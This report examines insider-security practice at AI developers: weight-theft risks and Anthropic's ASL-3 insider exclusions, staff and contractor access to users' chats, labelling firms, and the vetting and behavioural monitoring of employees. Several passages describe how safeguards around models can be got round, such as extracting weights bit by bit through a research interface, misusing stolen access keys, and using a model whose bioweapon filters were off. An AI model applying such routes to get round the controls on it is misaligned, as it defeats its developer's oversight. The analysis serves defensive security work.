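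Research into a model's inner workings is harder to support through the interface because it requires reading the model's internal data. The interface could return only the data each experiment needs, but a thief might request a little extra each time. If it returned up to one gigabyte per experiment, a thief could in principle extract two terabytes of weights over 2,000 experiments. The interface would need its own limit on total output, and someone would have to decide how much data an honest researcher needs.

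An incident in spring 2026 shows what such an interface can and can't protect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, whose biological weapons filters were off for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and stopped it within 90 minutes.

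Because the contractors did not copy the model's weights, Anthropic could end their access completely. But they could use the model for several weeks before the company noticed, and a person who wants a few dangerous answers can get them without the weights.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access to these systems. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. The names are misleading because they have nothing to do with skill. A receptionist who is an expert hacker is still a basic insider, and any engineer who is allowed to request access is a sophisticated one.

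The ASL-3 standard covers threats from basic insiders, but not from sophisticated insiders or any insider who works for a state. So although Anthropic applies two-party authorisation to its engineers, it does not promise that this would stop one who was determined to steal the weights. The name ASL-3 can also confuse readers who know RAND's scale, because the third level of that scale covers insiders with much more access than an outsider has.

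Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion in the same month that it first applied the standard. Anthropic explains in the policy's list of changes that the danger it had in mind comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen if someone found a general way to trick the model than if someone stole it. It argued that the few employees capable of theft do not add much to the risk.

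This reasoning is persuasive if an employee sells the weights to one rival company, but weaker if the employee publishes them. A single theft would then give everyone a model without safeguards, so the harm one thief could do matters more than the number of potential thieves.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers, saying that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Both explanations may be true, but the later one is more useful for judging the company's defences because in it the company admits a limit to them.

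The standard covers organised cybercrime groups, which would naturally try to hijack the account of an employee who has access to the weights. Anthropic has to protect its systems against a criminal misusing that account, though not against the employee misusing it. The security key, the approved laptop and the second person's approval help most against this kind of hijacking.

Anthropic's policy recommends much stricter controls for models that could take over most of the company's own research. These controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and ensure that a catastrophe does not become much easier to cause, even for malicious insiders with the greatest possible access. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

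### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Anthropic's weights are also in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own customers. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft, a critic argued in an online post that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A critic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic in AI, and that a senior executive at any of them could send such a team into a data centre. With unlimited physical access to the machines and control over the entry logs, the critic argued, the team could extract the weights without much difficulty. The critic put the chance that one of the three companies would think this worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The main complaint was that Anthropic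 didn't seem to be keeping a specific promise.

Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee argued that the scenario fell outside the policy because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. The employee reasoned that a cloud provider's staff could be insiders too, citing CISA's definition, which covers anyone with authorised access.

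The critic answered that everyone else consulted had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. If the wording is read literally, so that a sophisticated insider is anyone with access to systems that process weights, a data-centre technician who can walk up to the servers might qualify. The critic estimated that the exclusion would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers would expect.

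The employee then narrowed the claim, saying that sophisticated insiders had meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. The employee was not sure why the policy referred to "systems" instead. The standard therefore did cover protection against staff at cloud providers who can touch the machines but have no permission to read the weights. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but said this was an impression and that others had made the assessment.

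That reply answers, at least informally, the question of who counts, but not whether a provider's staff could get the weights out of a machine they control. Another participant thought they couldn't, and cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its employees can log in and read a customer's data. The security company NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. The critic replied that people with unlimited time alone with the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

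Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, records of who did what, and approval for access. An approval rule works well against a single dishonest technician, but less well against an executive who can order the approver to agree. Confidential computing would help because it doesn't rely on the provider's chain of command, though it would still have to withstand physical attacks on the chips.

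The employee promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 doesn't define an insider. The phrase that started the argument, "systems that process model weights", is still in the February 2026 risk report, which defines sophisticated insiders by their access to such systems.

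## Who inside can read training data and users' conversations

Some employees at an AI developer need to read users' conversations, though almost none need to open the weights. Support staff read them to fix a customer's problem, investigators read them to confirm that someone is misusing a model, and the people who train models read them to find bad answers. A user's privacy depends on how many of these people can open a conversation and on what stops everyone else from doing so.

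Sometimes only a policy prevents employees from reading users' conversations. A technical barrier still works when an employee ignores the policy, and the strongest kind is encryption with a key that the company doesn't hold. Access lists are stronger than a policy but weaker than such encryption, because the company can add a name in a minute.

### A consumer's conversation, from typing to deletion

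Encrypting a chatbot conversation in transit and in storage, as Anthropic says it does for Claude, protects it from a thief who taps the connection or steals a disk. It doesn't keep out the company's own staff, because the company's software has the key and decrypts the conversation whenever the user returns to it.

A user's privacy depends on access lists and the rules that govern them. Anthropic says its employees can't read consumer chats by default, with two exceptions. Users can agree to share a chat when they send feedback, and designated members of the trust and safety team can open one when they need it to enforce the usage policy.

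OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside suppliers to read ChatGPT conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. It says it logs all such access and requires readers to complete privacy training first. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained reviewers, some of whom work for suppliers, read a subset of chats with its Gemini chatbot.

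Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, flag chats that show signs of misuse, and a person may read the flagged chats. A classifier could flag the nurse's question by mistake, and she can't opt out of this kind of review. If Google's users turn off a setting called Keep Activity, Google stores new chats with the account for only 72 hours, but it may still use human reviewers to protect itself and others. OpenAI may keep even "temporary" chats for 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

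OpenAI may train on users' chats unless they opt out. In autumn 2025, Anthropic made its existing users choose whether to allow training, and it extended storage to five years for those who agreed (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a group of readers not covered by the two exceptions above. A small number of staff who work on model training can see chats from users who agreed, after software has removed the link to the user's ID. Google trains on saved chats while Keep Activity is on. Its reviewers judge Gemini's answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

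If the nurse deletes her chat, a copy may survive:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read a chat | Authorised staff and suppliers, for four reasons | Trust and safety staff; staff who receive feedback; a few training staff if the user allows training | Reviewers from Google and its suppliers, for a subset of chats |
| Use in training | Unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | While Keep Activity is on |
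| Safety review with training off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What can survive deletion | Chats already separated from the account; chats needed for security or legal reasons | Flagged chats, for up to two years; anything in a finished model or a training run in progress | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years |

All three companies can decrypt consumer chats, since their reviewers read them. The list of permitted reasons for reading chats is therefore a policy, and the technical barrier that enforces it is an access list. That barrier would not stop a dishonest member of the safety team, who is already on the access list.

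### Business accounts

Businesses get better terms. Many of them use a model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that OpenAI does not train on data from the API or its business versions of ChatGPT by default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes the same commitment for the API data that Anthropic keeps. Google tells users that work and school accounts may have different terms.

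Fewer employees are allowed to read business data, too. According to Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, OpenAI's staff may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, recover conversations with the customer's permission, or meet legal requirements. The rule for the API is looser. Under the wording that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, employees may access data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and specialised outside contractors may also have access.

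The best protection against employees reading a conversation later is not to keep it. OpenAI normally stores API requests in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have zero data retention, under which the company keeps neither the prompts nor the answers once it has replied. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them, and staff review them by hand. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

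A customer can also choose which company's staff read its conversations. AWS's *Data retention* describes one mode of Amazon's Bedrock service in which Amazon's staff review conversations and the model's developer never receives them. This helps a customer who trusts Amazon more than the developer.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. The company therefore keeps conversations with these models for 30 days. By default none of its staff can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after software flags it, and a log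 they can't alter records each access.

Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept, and OpenAI saw a business opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns across requests while preserving zero retention. Anthropic announced its own version in September. Both rely on encryption keys and storage that the customer controls.

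### Keys that the customer controls

A company can encrypt each customer's data with a different key and lock that key with a second one, which the customer controls through a cloud provider. The company's software can read the data only by having the provider unlock the first key. Someone who steals one customer's key can't read another's data, and a customer who loses confidence in the company can cut off its access.

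This arrangement alone doesn't keep out the company's staff. The software receives an unlocked key whenever it needs one, so an employee who controls the software may be able to read the data.

OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, is supposed to close this gap. The customer stores its conversations either on its own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, where they are encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated checks look for patterns of misuse across the conversations. When they find one, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the full alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff do not see the content even then.

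Anthropic's counterpart is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic, and alerts go to the customer's employees. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers wanted their own people to review the alerts, since strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Insiders can still have access under this arrangement. A bank employee's conversations with Claude, for example, may now be open to a colleague in the bank's security department, who is more likely than an Anthropic employee to know the person who wrote them.

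In both designs, a program still has to read the text to check it, so the protection is only as good as the barrier between that program and the people who maintain it. If an engineer could add a line of code that copies the text elsewhere, the promise that staff can't read it would rest partly on policy. Confidential computing could provide a technical barrier, because the key server would not unlock the data for altered software. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and lists software updates among the remaining difficulties.

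OpenAI's API terms also give it more discretion than the announcement suggests. It can withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models by giving written notice. Under one alternative, OpenAI keeps the content encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise, which implies that somebody could decrypt it. Under another, called Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read any content the classifiers flag. OpenAI reserves this option for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

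These protections don't apply to the nurse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which zero data retention never covered either.

### Removing names and summarising

The company holds the key to consumer chats, but it can still hide whose chat a reviewer is reading. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before any review for training and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to suppliers.

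Removing identifying details from chats works well for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, but badly when the text itself identifies its author. A chat can contain a signature, an address or a description of a rare illness, and filters miss some of these. Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider in 2025 that they often saw names, phone numbers and selfies that users had shared. Unpublished scientific results are even harder to disguise, because a specialist may recognise which laboratory produced them.

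Once a company removes the names from chats, it can't tell which ones belong to a particular user, so it can't delete them when that user asks. This is probably why OpenAI exempts such chats from its 30-day limit.

Anthropic's Clio system lets employees answer questions about users in general without seeing the raw text of conversations. It sorts conversations by topic and gives staff a description of each group. Anthropic says that Clio strips out private details, reports only on groups above a minimum size, and automatically checks the results for anything that could identify a person or a small group. If the minimum were 100 users, for example, staff could learn that thousands of people ask for help with tax returns, but a topic that only three biologists had raised would not appear.

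Summaries are no use for investigating one suspicious account, for which someone has to read what the user wrote. That is where logs matter.

### Logged access with a reason

According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the company gives some business customers a record of each time one of its employees reads their data. When a reviewer opens a message, an internal tool records the time, the message's identifier, the reviewer's team and the reason, which is either a safety review or an incident investigation. The customer receives this entry within two business days and can use the identifier to find the request the reviewer read, but does not learn the reviewer's name.

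The record covers only reading by humans, but classifiers also scan the same messages without creating entries. Anthropic offers the service on request to eligible API customers, but not to users with consumer accounts or ordinary business subscriptions to the Claude app, so most people who use Claude can't get this record.

Anthropic's own tools also generate the entries, so an administrator who could read the underlying storage without those tools might leave none. Customers who control their encryption keys have a partial check, because their cloud provider separately logs each use of the key. But Anthropic's systems keep an unlocked key for short periods, so a single improper reading may not appear in the provider's log either.

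A log deters snooping only if someone examines it. Suppose 100 reviewers each open 80 conversations a day, which makes 8,000 entries. If an auditor checks a random 1% of them, a reviewer who has looked up five acquaintances has only about a 5% chance that any of the five entries lands in the sample:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05

It's much better to have software compare every entry with the record of flags. It can then immediately detect a "safety review" of a conversation that no classifier flagged and no user reported. The method fails if reviewers can flag conversations themselves, so a second person should confirm those flags, much as with requests to access model weights.

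### Training data and labelling firms

Rules about who may read training data are much vaguer than those for conversations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists training data, model weights and customer data among the critical assets that its security programme protects. It describes staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity and outside audits, but doesn't specify which employees may open a dataset.

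Some training data comes with obligations to its suppliers. OpenAI obtains part of its data through partnerships, and Anthropic buys some datasets from third parties. A publisher that licenses its archive for training has reason to worry that one of the developer's employees will copy it and pass it on. The developer could give the training programs access to the full archive and let researchers see only samples, which are enough to check how well the cleaning software works. Whether developers do this depends on their contracts, which they rarely publish.

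Human-written training examples are sensitive because the instructions for writing them reveal what the developer considers a good answer and where its model is weak. A developer that wants its model to improve at tax law, for example, may pay lawyers to write questions and ideal answers. The lawyers usually work through a labelling firm, which may serve several rivals at once. This leaves research secrets in the hands of temporary workers whom the developer has never met. Dividing information by project helps only if the labelling firm does it too.

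Business Insider found in June 2025 that one such firm, Scale AI, had kept instructions and other project files for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some were labeled "confidential". Scale AI disabled public sharing in response. There is no public evidence that a rival used the files.

OpenAI may also send selected portions of user conversations to outside firms for labelling and safety work, under confidentiality agreements. These agreements give OpenAI grounds to sue after a leak, but they are not a technical barrier.

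Hazardous material is the hardest case. To teach a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, someone has to write such requests and judge the answers, and may need a model with its safety filters off. Contractors at labelling firms misused Anthropic's models in spring 2026. A developer could reserve this work for a small, vetted team on computers that can't send data out, and give suppliers only harmless material. That would slow the work and concentrate the dangerous knowledge in fewer people.

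### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like finding

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that attack bacteria. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system used in gene editing. About 950 AI agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, and Anthropic said its scientists gave only high-level direction. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same system. He had shared dissertation drafts and analyses with Claude through his private account, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting.

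Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and said he couldn't prove it had. He suggested that information about his research might have reached the model through training, but thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search with much more prior knowledge than the announcement implied.

Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The claim about access fits Anthropic's published rules, which let safety and training staff, but not biologists, read consumer chats. The claim about training is harder to reconcile with its consumer terms, since Anthropic trains on chats when users allow it. Anthropic may have meant only the model that made the discovery, or only Mestre's transcripts.

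Coincidence is also possible, because two groups that start from the same public data can notice the same pattern. The agents searched for a known family of enzymes, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had already identified this enzyme. The repeating DNA beside its gene and an additional protein appeared to be new.

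An access log would show whether anyone had opened Mestre's chats, provided it covers consumer accounts and every route to the data. His privacy setting and its history would show whether Anthropic was allowed to train on them. If it was, an auditor could search the training data for distinctive phrases from his drafts, even if his name had been removed.

But these checks test the explanation Mestre considers less likely. To test the other one, an auditor would need the instructions the biologists gave the agents, any earlier searches they had run, and the agents' own notes. It would support Anthropic if the first instruction asked only for interesting new examples of the enzyme, as the company says, and it would support Mestre if the instructions already mentioned repeats beside the gene.

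### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that his prompts could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

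OpenAI's claim about the prompts is easier to check than most. If OpenAI finalized the training dataset before Buckmaster's first relevant prompt, the prompts can't have shaped the model's weights. OpenAI could show an auditor the date and a digital fingerprint of the dataset to prove that nobody had changed it since. The auditor would also have to confirm that the agents couldn't look up stored prompts while they worked, because a model can use documents it wasn't trained on.

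A person could also have read the prompts, and the access log is the right evidence for checking that. OpenAI says it records all human access to consumer conversations. If the log had no entries for Buckmaster's account in those months, that would count strongly in OpenAI's favour, although the auditor would need to know whether an engineer could have bypassed the log.

Passing all of these checks would not answer Buckmaster's main complaint, which is about what OpenAI had heard. One sentence about a promising method can save a mathematician months, and no rule about stored conversations covers a remark at a conference. The agents' first instructions would reveal more. If those instructions named the method, someone at OpenAI must have chosen it, and the auditor could ask that person where it came from. If the method first appears in the agents' notes after many failed attempts, the agents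 more likely found it themselves.

An audit of this kind would require OpenAI to open research records that it normally keeps even from most of its own staff, and Buckmaster to let an outsider read his prompts. Since Alpöge works for OpenAI's closest rival, the auditor would have to be independent of both companies and report only the conclusions.

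## Vetting, monitoring and investigating people and AI agents

An AI developer decides whether to trust people before giving them badges, and has to keep checking that decision until they leave. The closest thing to a standard model is the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA first issued the guide in 2020 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, published a revised edition on 9 September 2026. The guide is for organisations of every kind, so an AI developer has to adapt it.

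### CISA's model

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists what CISA expects of an effective programme. The organisation should know its most important assets, assess the risk from individual insiders, and control and track access. It should also protect potential victims and weak spots, and work directly with people who seem to be moving towards harmful behaviour before they act.

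The guide recommends a group drawn from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy staff, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Each department sees only part of a person's behaviour. Human resources may know that a researcher has just missed a promotion, IT may see that he is downloading more than usual, and the guards may notice that he now comes in on Sundays. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they justify a closer look. A group that can combine this information has a lot of power over employees, which is a good reason to include the legal and privacy staff.

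CISA's *Human Resources' Role in Preventing Insider Threats* (2024) lists conflicts with colleagues, skipped security training, disciplinary action, threats on social media and visible financial or personal stress as warning signs. Some of these fit workplace violence, which CISA also has to cover, better than espionage. A spy trained by an intelligence service to be an agreeable colleague may show none of them.

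Insider incidents take an average of 81 days to contain, according to research that CISA cites. In that time, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could send out two terabytes of model weights four times. A cap on outgoing data therefore helps only a company that contains incidents much faster than average.

Little public evidence shows how AI developers' own programmes work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited Anthropic with an insider-threat detection programme because its published policy indicated one. The policy is evidence of a commitment, but it does not show whether the programme would catch anyone. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the company has a security team with experience in insider risk and related fields.

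The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency requires companies that handle classified US government information to gather, combine and report signs of insider threats (DCSA, 2026). Their cleared employees must also report adverse information that could affect a colleague's eligibility for access to classified material. These rules don't cover most commercial AI research.

### Screening before and after hiring

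CISA advises employers to verify a candidate's résumé, contact references, check for relevant criminal records and follow up on anything odd in the interview, within the limits of privacy and fair-hiring laws. These checks can expose a candidate who has invented a degree, but they are much weaker against a planted candidate, whose degree and references may be genuine.

Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies look at more of a person's life, including financial stability, foreign contacts and preferences, substance use, gaps in employment and behaviour on social media. Debt, for example, can make someone easier to bribe. They also suggest that AI developers create internal systems similar to government security clearances, and that US agencies give them intelligence about insider threats. This intelligence would help with vetting because a company that phones a referee has no way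 of knowing whether he works for a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI had tightened its staff vetting by July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Financial Times report that cited unnamed sources. The published summaries do not describe the new checks.

A check made at hiring also goes out of date. Someone who joined at 24 to work on a website may, at 29, have gambling debts and the authority to approve requests for model weights. Gekker and colleagues want companies to repeat the checks periodically, and whenever a person's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Checking when access changes is probably more useful, because it directs the most intrusive questions, such as those about personal finances, to the few people who could do the most damage rather than to all staff.

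### Teaching staff to recognise an approach

A Wall Street Journal article by Wells, Woo and Bobrowsky, republished by Mint, describes a scenario that OpenAI uses in staff training. A spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee and, over several visits, asks about the employee's work. People familiar with the sessions told the newspaper that OpenAI also warns of offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and spies who use romance or sex. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

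OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has recruited a cleaner or kitchen worker to spy. The company repeats these reminders on Slack.

Training is one of the few controls that can protect an idea short enough to explain in a sentence, because access lists don't affect what an employee says at a playground. A useful training scenario is another parent there who keeps asking about the employee's work. No single question would be improper, so an employee who waits for an obviously suspicious one may wait too long. A rule to report any new acquaintance who keeps returning to the subject of work is easier to follow. The security team can then check whether other employees have met the same person.

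None of the companies has published figures on whether the training works. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, argues that punitive annual or quarterly courses have failed and that employees learn more from short prompts at the moment they make a mistake. Aalto has an interest in this conclusion because Hoxhunt sells such training, but frequent reminders are plausibly better than an annual video. Training does little to stop an employee who already intends to steal, and it may teach him what the company looks for.

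### Reviewing who still needs access

People collect permissions as they move between teams. In an access review, managers or system owners check these permissions and remove those no longer needed. A manager with 40 staff who each have 30 permissions has 1,200 entries to check, and will be tempted to approve them all. The company can shorten the task by letting permissions expire after, say, 90 days without use, so the manager only has to decide on the unusual ones.

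Reviewers should also look at combinations of permissions. Permission to request access to weights may be harmless, and so may permission to edit the list of approvers, but someone with both could add a friend who would approve the request. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, also quoted in Alger's article, recommends software that continuously looks for such "toxic combinations". Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, also prefers continuous checks to occasional reviews, according to SecureWorld. Both companies sell products for managing access, but a permission that becomes dangerous just after an annual review would indeed stay in place until the next one.

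### Why most alerts are false

Behavioural monitoring compares what people do with what is normal for them or their role. Software might record that an engineer usually opens 30 files a day, during office hours, in two repositories. If she opens 900 files at three in the morning in a repository she has never used, the software raises an alert. As with a fingerprint reader, the company sets the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more thieves but also flags more honest people.

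Normal work often looks like theft. Aalto gives the example of one employee who downloads 50 files for a presentation at the weekend and another who downloads 50 to steal them, and the logs may be identical.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious employees and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which would be impressive for such a difficult task. It produces 4.5 true alerts on average, and 1% of the 4,995 honest employees makes about 50 false ones. The share of alerts that are right is:

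4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.95) ≈ 0.08

About 92% of alerts flag employees who have done nothing wrong. This happens even with a working detector because honest employees outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. A small error rate among honest employees therefore produces more alerts than all the malicious employees do.

Nobody knows how many malicious insiders any AI developer has. After the arrest of one OpenAI employee, Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That is a guess, and Watt's firm sells threat assessments, but the arithmetic is similar for 3 or 10 malicious insiders.

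A company can raise the share of correct alerts in several ways:

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 5 malicious, 1% of honest staff flagged | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The same staff, 0.1% of honest staff flagged | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| The same staff, with two independent detectors that must agree | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| One project of 150 people, 1 malicious, 1% of honest staff flagged | 0.9 | 1.5 | 38% |

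The result for two detectors is too good to expect in practice, because real detectors are rarely independent. An engineer rushing to meet a deadline will work at night and download more than usual, so both detectors may flag her for the same innocent reason. The last row shows that short access lists make monitoring work better, because the company can apply it to just the 150 people who can reach a valuable secret. This holds only if spies are more common among them than in the company as a whole.

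False alerts also accumulate. If the detector reassesses employees each month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 11% of honest employees, or more than 560 people, at least once in a year. In practice, it will probably flag the same people repeatedly because their jobs are unusual, which is unpleasant for them but allows the company to adjust the detector.

OpenAI uses AI models to assess almost all its initial security alerts before a person sees them, according to Brockman. He doesn't specify how many of these alerts concern staff. Such a system can discard obvious false alarms with little effort, but it can also discard real alerts. If it wrongly closed one real alert in ten, a detector that catches 90% of malicious staff would in effect catch 81%.

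An alert that is right 8% of the time is reason enough to ask someone about their activity, but far too weak to support an accusation. For a mass download, Haber suggests requiring extra verification or approval before the transfer continues. This delays an honest engineer by only a few minutes, and it forces a thief to explain the download while the data is still inside the company.

### From a report to an investigation

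Colleagues notice things that software can't, such as a researcher photographing other people's screens. CISA advises employers to handle colleagues' reports discreetly and to present reporting as a way of helping a co-worker. Employees also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes, because someone who has emailed a file to the wrong address will keep quiet if the last person who admitted doing so was fired.

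The person who receives the report must have the authority to act on it and be willing to do so. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring of model tests did reach executives, but the executives put speed first.

Investigators might begin by discreetly asking the employee's manager whether a current task explains the behaviour. If it doesn't, they should preserve the relevant logs before the employee learns of the inquiry, and then compare computer records with door records. They may also reduce the employee's access during the investigation. An interview makes sense only after that, with human resources and a lawyer involved. The standard proposed by Thiergart and colleagues requires a mixed team of this kind, drawing on US government rules for combining technical and non-technical information in one place.

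Investigators are insiders with unusually broad access. Someone who can read any employee's messages could sell them or use them to settle a grudge. The company should require a second person's approval before an investigator opens a colleague's messages, and someone outside the investigations team should review its searches.

OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team in 2025. It confirmed the change to The Information, a technology news outlet, whose report Zafar summarises in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company said it needed to adapt the team to the wider set of threats it faced as it grew. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was strengthening its security, so the company may have been replacing the team's skills rather than abandoning the work. Critics could still reasonably see the dismissals as a cut to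 the staff who were supposed to prevent theft. Zafar doesn't say how many people left or whether OpenAI replaced them, and either fact would be better evidence than the company's explanation.

### When someone leaves

The revised CISA guide pays particular attention to involuntary departures. Security Today reports that the guide recommends that employers coordinate the dismissal with IT and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment, and allow no unescorted visits afterwards.

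If a manager dismisses an engineer at ten in the morning and IT disables her account at five, she has seven hours of access and a new motive to misuse it. It is safer to disable the account during the meeting, while a colleague waits to help her collect her belongings. CISA also advises employers to treat the person with dignity and minimize embarrassment, which is decent and removes one motive for revenge.

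Resignations are harder to manage because employees usually decide to leave weeks before they tell anyone. An employee who wants to take files to a rival can copy them before giving notice. The company therefore has to review its logs when an employee resigns, which it can do only if it has kept them long enough. AI researchers often move between rival companies, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files.

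An exit interview gives the company a chance to learn about a departing employee's grievances and remind her what she must keep secret, but it can't make her forget what she knows.

### Suspicion by nationality

Several Trump administration officials have called Chinese nationals working at AI and technology companies a security weakness, alleging that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal article. The article also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

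Nationality is a very poor way to find a spy. Some governments can put pressure on their citizens abroad by threatening relatives at home, and this is a real risk that most American employees do not face. But suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from one such country, and 4 of the 5 malicious insiders are among them, an assumption that favours screening by nationality. A company that treated all 1,000 as suspects would be right about only 0.4% of them, compared with 8% for the behavioural detector, and would miss the fifth insider.

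It might also deprive the company of information. If the security services visit an employee's family at home, the company needs to know, but she is unlikely to report the visit if she expects that doing so will lose her the project. US employment law also generally forbids employers to treat staff worse because of their national origin.

Gekker and colleagues' criterion of "foreign contacts and preferences" doesn't name any country and could apply equally to an American with a business partner abroad. In practice, it would fall mostly on immigrants, nearly all of whom have family in another country. It would be fairer for the company to ask everyone in a sensitive job whether anybody has pressured them, explain what help is available, and give everyone in the same job the same limited access. This protects the company against a coerced employee of any nationality.

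### Surveillance and whistleblowers

Close monitoring could drive away the researchers whose work it is supposed to protect. They can easily find jobs elsewhere, and many come from universities where nobody reads their messages. No AI developer seems to have published figures on how many employees leave because of surveillance, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, which sells monitoring products, told Alger that the aim is not "blanket employee surveillance" but enough context to respond in proportion. This is easier to apply to assets than to people, because a developer can record every access to its weights and secret projects without reading employees' private conversations. It can also tell its staff what it records, who may see it and for how long. The objection to this limited approach is that it would miss a careful thief's discussions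 of his plans, but monitoring the company's Slack would probably miss them too, because he would have them elsewhere.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's security team traces leaks to the press with a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The claim comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever identified anyone.

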